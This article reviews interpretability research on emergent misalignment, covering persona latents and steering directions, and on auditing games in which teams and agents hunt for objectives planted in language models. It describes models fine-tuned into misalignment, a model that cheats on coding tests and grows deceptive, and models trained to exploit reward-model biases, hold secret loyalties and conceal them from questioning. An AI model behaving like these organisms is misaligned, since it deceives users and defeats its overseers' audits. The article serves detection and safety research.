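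*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that a model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when the training requests said the code was for a security course, so the code alone can't explain it.

Three groups then looked for the cause inside a model. Each reported one or more directions in activation space that make a model more or less misaligned.

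### A latent for toxic characters

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the model's middle layer, using text from its original training data. They also fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. Their search had three steps:

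1. Measure each latent's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and keep the 1,000 latents that rose most.
2. Steer the original model with each of these, and keep the ten that cause the most misalignment while no more than 10% of answers are incoherent.
3. Subtract the same latents in the fine-tuned models to see whether misalignment falls.

Wang and colleagues called the strongest latent "toxic persona". It was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks in which a user asks a model to adopt a persona. Adding it to GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

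The rise in this latent also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. That test is partly circular, because they had ranked latents by their rise in nine of the same misaligned models. Two other results are more informative. The latent rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the misalignment score was still 0%. It also rose in a copy of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tests. This copy's misalignment score was also 0%, but it had become more deceptive.

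Wang and colleagues also found evidence for a persona without using the SAE. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, and read the text it wrote before answering. The model sometimes referred to itself as "AntiGPT" or mentioned a "bad boy persona". This fits the SAE result but comes from a different model.

### Directions from averages

Anna Soligo and colleagues studied a misaligned, fine-tuned version of the open model Qwen2.5-14B. They computed a difference-of-means direction, v, from its activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding v to the original model made it misaligned. Nadaf reports that ablating v at every layer of the fine-tuned model reduced misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. In two versions fine-tuned on other data, ablating the same direction removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment. All three versions were fine-tuned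 from the same model, so the transfer doesn't show that a separately trained model would have a matching direction.

Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic started with a description of a trait, such as "evil", and prompted an ordinary model to show the trait or avoid it, so they did not need a misaligned model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the resulting persona vector as another difference of means. Chen's group reported that they could use these vectors to predict how fine-tuning would change a model's traits, and that steering along them changed the traits in either direction.

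Nadaf also lists limits that Chen's group acknowledged. The vectors' success at monitoring a model came mostly from differences between types of prompt, and it shrank once the researchers controlled for prompt type. Bad traits also tended to rise and fall together, so a vector for "evil" may partly represent bad behaviour in general.

### Did they find the same thing?

Later papers, such as *Concept Influence* (2026), cite the three results side by side. The results are similar accounts of different models, which is weaker evidence for a single cause than two methods agreeing on one model. Wang and colleagues worked on GPT-4o, whose weights are not public, so outside researchers can't compare its toxic persona latent with a direction found by another method.

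Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *Delta-Crosscoder*, a study that included Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models, here the original and a fine-tuned version. *Delta-Crosscoder* adds a training term that favours latents explaining how the two models differ. In models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, Kassem and colleagues found one latent that controlled misalignment and another that controlled refusals. The misalignment latent also made the original model misaligned.

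They also measured the cosine between these latents and persona vectors built by Chen's method. Two directions with a low cosine can still work through the same mechanism. For example, if each has a cosine of 0.5 with a third direction and they have nothing else in common, their cosine with each other is only 0.25. But if later layers respond only to the third direction, steering along either of the first two will have the same effect.

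Something similar may happen in Soligo's fine-tuned models. Some of these had the smallest possible LoRA adapter, which writes along a single direction. That direction had a cosine similarity of just 0.04 with the average difference v. But by layer 40, later in the network, the changes the two directions produced had a cosine similarity of 0.42, according to Nadaf.

### Removing a persona before and after training

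Nadaf tested whether a direction built from prompts matters in models that became misaligned through fine-tuning. He ran each answer through the unmodified Qwen2.5-14B twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The answer's wording was identical both times, so differences in content could not affect the result. For each of four subjects, he extracted a small set of directions, called a persona subspace, from the differences in activations.

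The subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 657 times the overlap of random subspaces. That ratio is weak evidence by itself, because subspaces for writing style, built the same way, overlapped by 0.801. The persona directions shared across subjects overlapped with the shared style directions by only 0.182, which is better evidence and the sort of comparison Campbell and Fiske recommended.

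Removing the persona subspace during fine-tuning completely prevented misalignment, but removing it afterwards had much less effect. The table compares this with Soligo's results on the same base model.

| What the researchers removed | When | Effect on misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference v, every layer | After fine-tuning | 17% to 0.25% |
| Average difference v, layer 24 only | After fine-tuning | 17% to 4% |
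| Persona subspace, three layers | After fine-tuning | Fell by 36% |
| Persona subspace, three layers | Throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% to 0.0% |
| Random subspace, three layers | Throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% to 27.5% |

Removing v at one layer cut misalignment by about three quarters, while removing the persona subspace at three layers cut it by about a third. The two studies used different test questions and judges, so the rates can't be compared exactly, but the prompts seem to have captured only part of what the fine-tuned models use. But Nadaf acknowledges that his operation may simply be weaker.

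The perfect score for prevention is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the model stopped learning what it was being trained to do. Its score for giving the bad advice in its training data fell from 0.902 to zero, and a method that blocks this learning will also block anything that follows from it. The injection experiment doesn't have this problem. Adding the subspace to the original model raised misaligned answers from 0% to 45.4% as the dose increased, and a random vector of the same size had no effect.

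Blocking changes to the weights gave a different result from blocking the activations. When Nadaf prevented the weights from changing along the persona subspace, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. The subspace may still matter, because weight changes in other directions can move later activations into it, as the rising cosine in Soligo's models suggests.

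### Pushing in the wrong direction

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that steering a model away from a persona direction linked to misalignment during training can increase misalignment. When they fine-tuned all the weights of a Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice, steering away from the direction raised misalignment from about 24% to about 50%. Steering along random directions did not raise it.

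Removal and steering do different things to an activation h. For a direction v of length 1:

removal: h − (v·h)v

steering away: h − αv

If the harmful training answers require a component of 2 along v and steering subtracts 5, the model can reduce its training error by learning to write 7. Once the steering stops, the component is 7 instead of 2. Removal sets the component to zero whatever the model writes, so writing more doesn't reduce the error. Drake and Eberstadt also tried removal, which reduced misalignment from 21% to 10%.

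The same reasoning explains a counterintuitive method from Chen's group, which added the unwanted persona vector during training and removed it afterwards. The added vector supplied the component needed to produce the training answers, so there was less pressure on the model to learn it.

Drake and Eberstadt also found that training on insecure code doesn't always move a model towards the persona. When they trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA, the activations moved towards the persona direction and 3.4% of answers were misaligned. When they updated all the weights on the same data, the activations moved slightly away from that direction and only 0.3% of answers were misaligned. So a direction can control misalignment in one fine-tuned model without explaining what fine-tuning does in general.

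### One persona or several?

The ten latents that Wang and colleagues found differed in their effects. Steering with the toxic persona latent made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often but did not make it less accurate, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors. Soligo's group likewise found separate directions for particular forms of misalignment, and noted that one effective direction doesn't rule out a more complex representation.

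SAEs have given similar results in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examined four models after harmful fine-tuning. In all four, the latents that became more active included some for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, which overlaps with the list from GPT-4o. Because these results all come from SAEs, they don't show whether different methods agree.

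Average differences have produced conflicting results. Soligo's group found that models fine-tuned on different datasets develop similar directions. Nadaf reports that fine-tuning moved the activations of three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-14B in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. But *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) looked for the same pattern in a related effect and found that the directions depended on the subject, with no single vector for "evilness". The training set-ups differed, so both results may be correct.

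These similarities may also partly reflect what the answers were about. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), which builds its directions from average differences too, warns that they may encode the content or style of the answers. Two models that give similar bad answers would then have similar directions even if they had become misaligned in different ways. Nadaf avoids this problem for content by using identical answers, which is a good reason to prefer his way of building the contrast.

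There is also behavioural evidence against a single evil persona. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared fine-tuned models with models that were prompted to be evil. The fine-tuned models' answers became less evil as test questions became more distant from the training data. The prompted models showed no consistent relationship. Their correlations averaged −0.08 but ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. This is a problem for using Chen's approach to explain emergent misalignment, because a vector built from prompts may describe how a model acts out a trait on request.

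### A planted objective

Wang and colleagues point out that their case was easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for. In 2025, Sam Marks and others at Anthropic ran an auditing game in which four teams examined a language model with a hidden objective and had to work out what was wrong with it without knowing what to look for.

The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. Marks's group first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 reward-model biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

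Three teams found the objective, using SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not find the objective.

Because Marks's group had trained the objective into the model, they could mark each team's answer right or wrong, which is rarely possible in interpretability. They couldn't check claims about the network's internals in the same way, because they didn't know which directions or heads carry the objective.

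All three methods may also have benefited from the training documents, which described the biases in plain language. A search of the data could find those descriptions directly. The group had trained their SAE on the same documents, which could have given it latents for the subject. Unusual prompts could make the model repeat text from the documents. If so, the methods' success is weaker evidence that each would work on a model whose objective nobody had written down.

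### Repeating the game with an open model

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, removed part of this advantage. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents but examined it with an existing SAE that had not been trained on them. From the 20 latents most active at the start of the model's replies, they picked one that was also active where the model exploited a bias, for instance by recommending a film or adding needless decimal places. This latent was also active on the invented documents.

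This suggests that an SAE can link the behaviour to its source even if it wasn't trained on the documents. But the researchers already knew the objective when they chose the latent. In the original Llama, the same latent responds mainly to scientific and technical text, including some about machine learning. A team that didn't know the objective might have overlooked the latent, and the researchers say they are unsure whether it would have helped.

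Two unusual prompts had revealed information about the biases in the original game. One asked the model to write the user's next message and worked in 1.2% of samples. The other asked it to continue a third-person description of an assistant and worked in 11.4%. In the replication, both rates fell to nearly zero after the researchers trained the model to resist questioning. The prompts' success therefore depended on details of the original model or its training.

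A follow-up on this open model, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, compared replies that hid the objective with replies that admitted it. It found 43 latents that were consistently more active during concealment, even after a strict correction for the number of latents tested. The difference disappeared when the analysis covered whole conversations instead of only the model's replies.

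These latents may not represent an intention to hide something. Concealing and confessing replies use different words, and some of the latents seem to track the wording. *When are concealment features learned*, a sequel, describes one as appreciative deflection and another as boilerplate self-description. A third was absent from the original Llama and appeared only with training, which makes it a better candidate for representing an intention to hide something. Steering with it would test whether it affects concealment.

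### Fifty-six hidden behaviours

Testing on one planted objective can't show which methods work in general. So for *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour with either invented documents describing it or example conversations demonstrating it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a milder and a stronger method.

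An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
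| Choosing how the reply begins, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not use the model's activations. SAEs and the logit lens provided little benefit on any type of model. How well steering worked depended on the vector. A vector for honesty made the agent do worse, while one built from text that tends to bring out confessions beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

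How researchers planted a behaviour mattered as much as the tool. With the milder training against confession, tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on invented documents, but only from 33.5% to 34.4% on models trained on conversations. This supports the suspicion about the original game, since such documents seem to make a hidden behaviour easier to find with several methods at once.

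These scores measure how well one agent used each tool, not how much the tool revealed. AuditBench found that some tools produced relevant evidence that the agent ignored, lost among irrelevant results or failed to turn into a hypothesis. This could partly explain the low score for SAEs.

Tools with similar average success rates also succeeded on different behaviours. One extra tool gave the agent summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program. The agent's overall success rate with this tool was 30.9%, slightly lower than with ordinary chat. With Petri, it identified models that defer too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with ordinary chat. But it identified a hidden concern with animal welfare in 37 runs with Petri, compared with 60 with ordinary chat.
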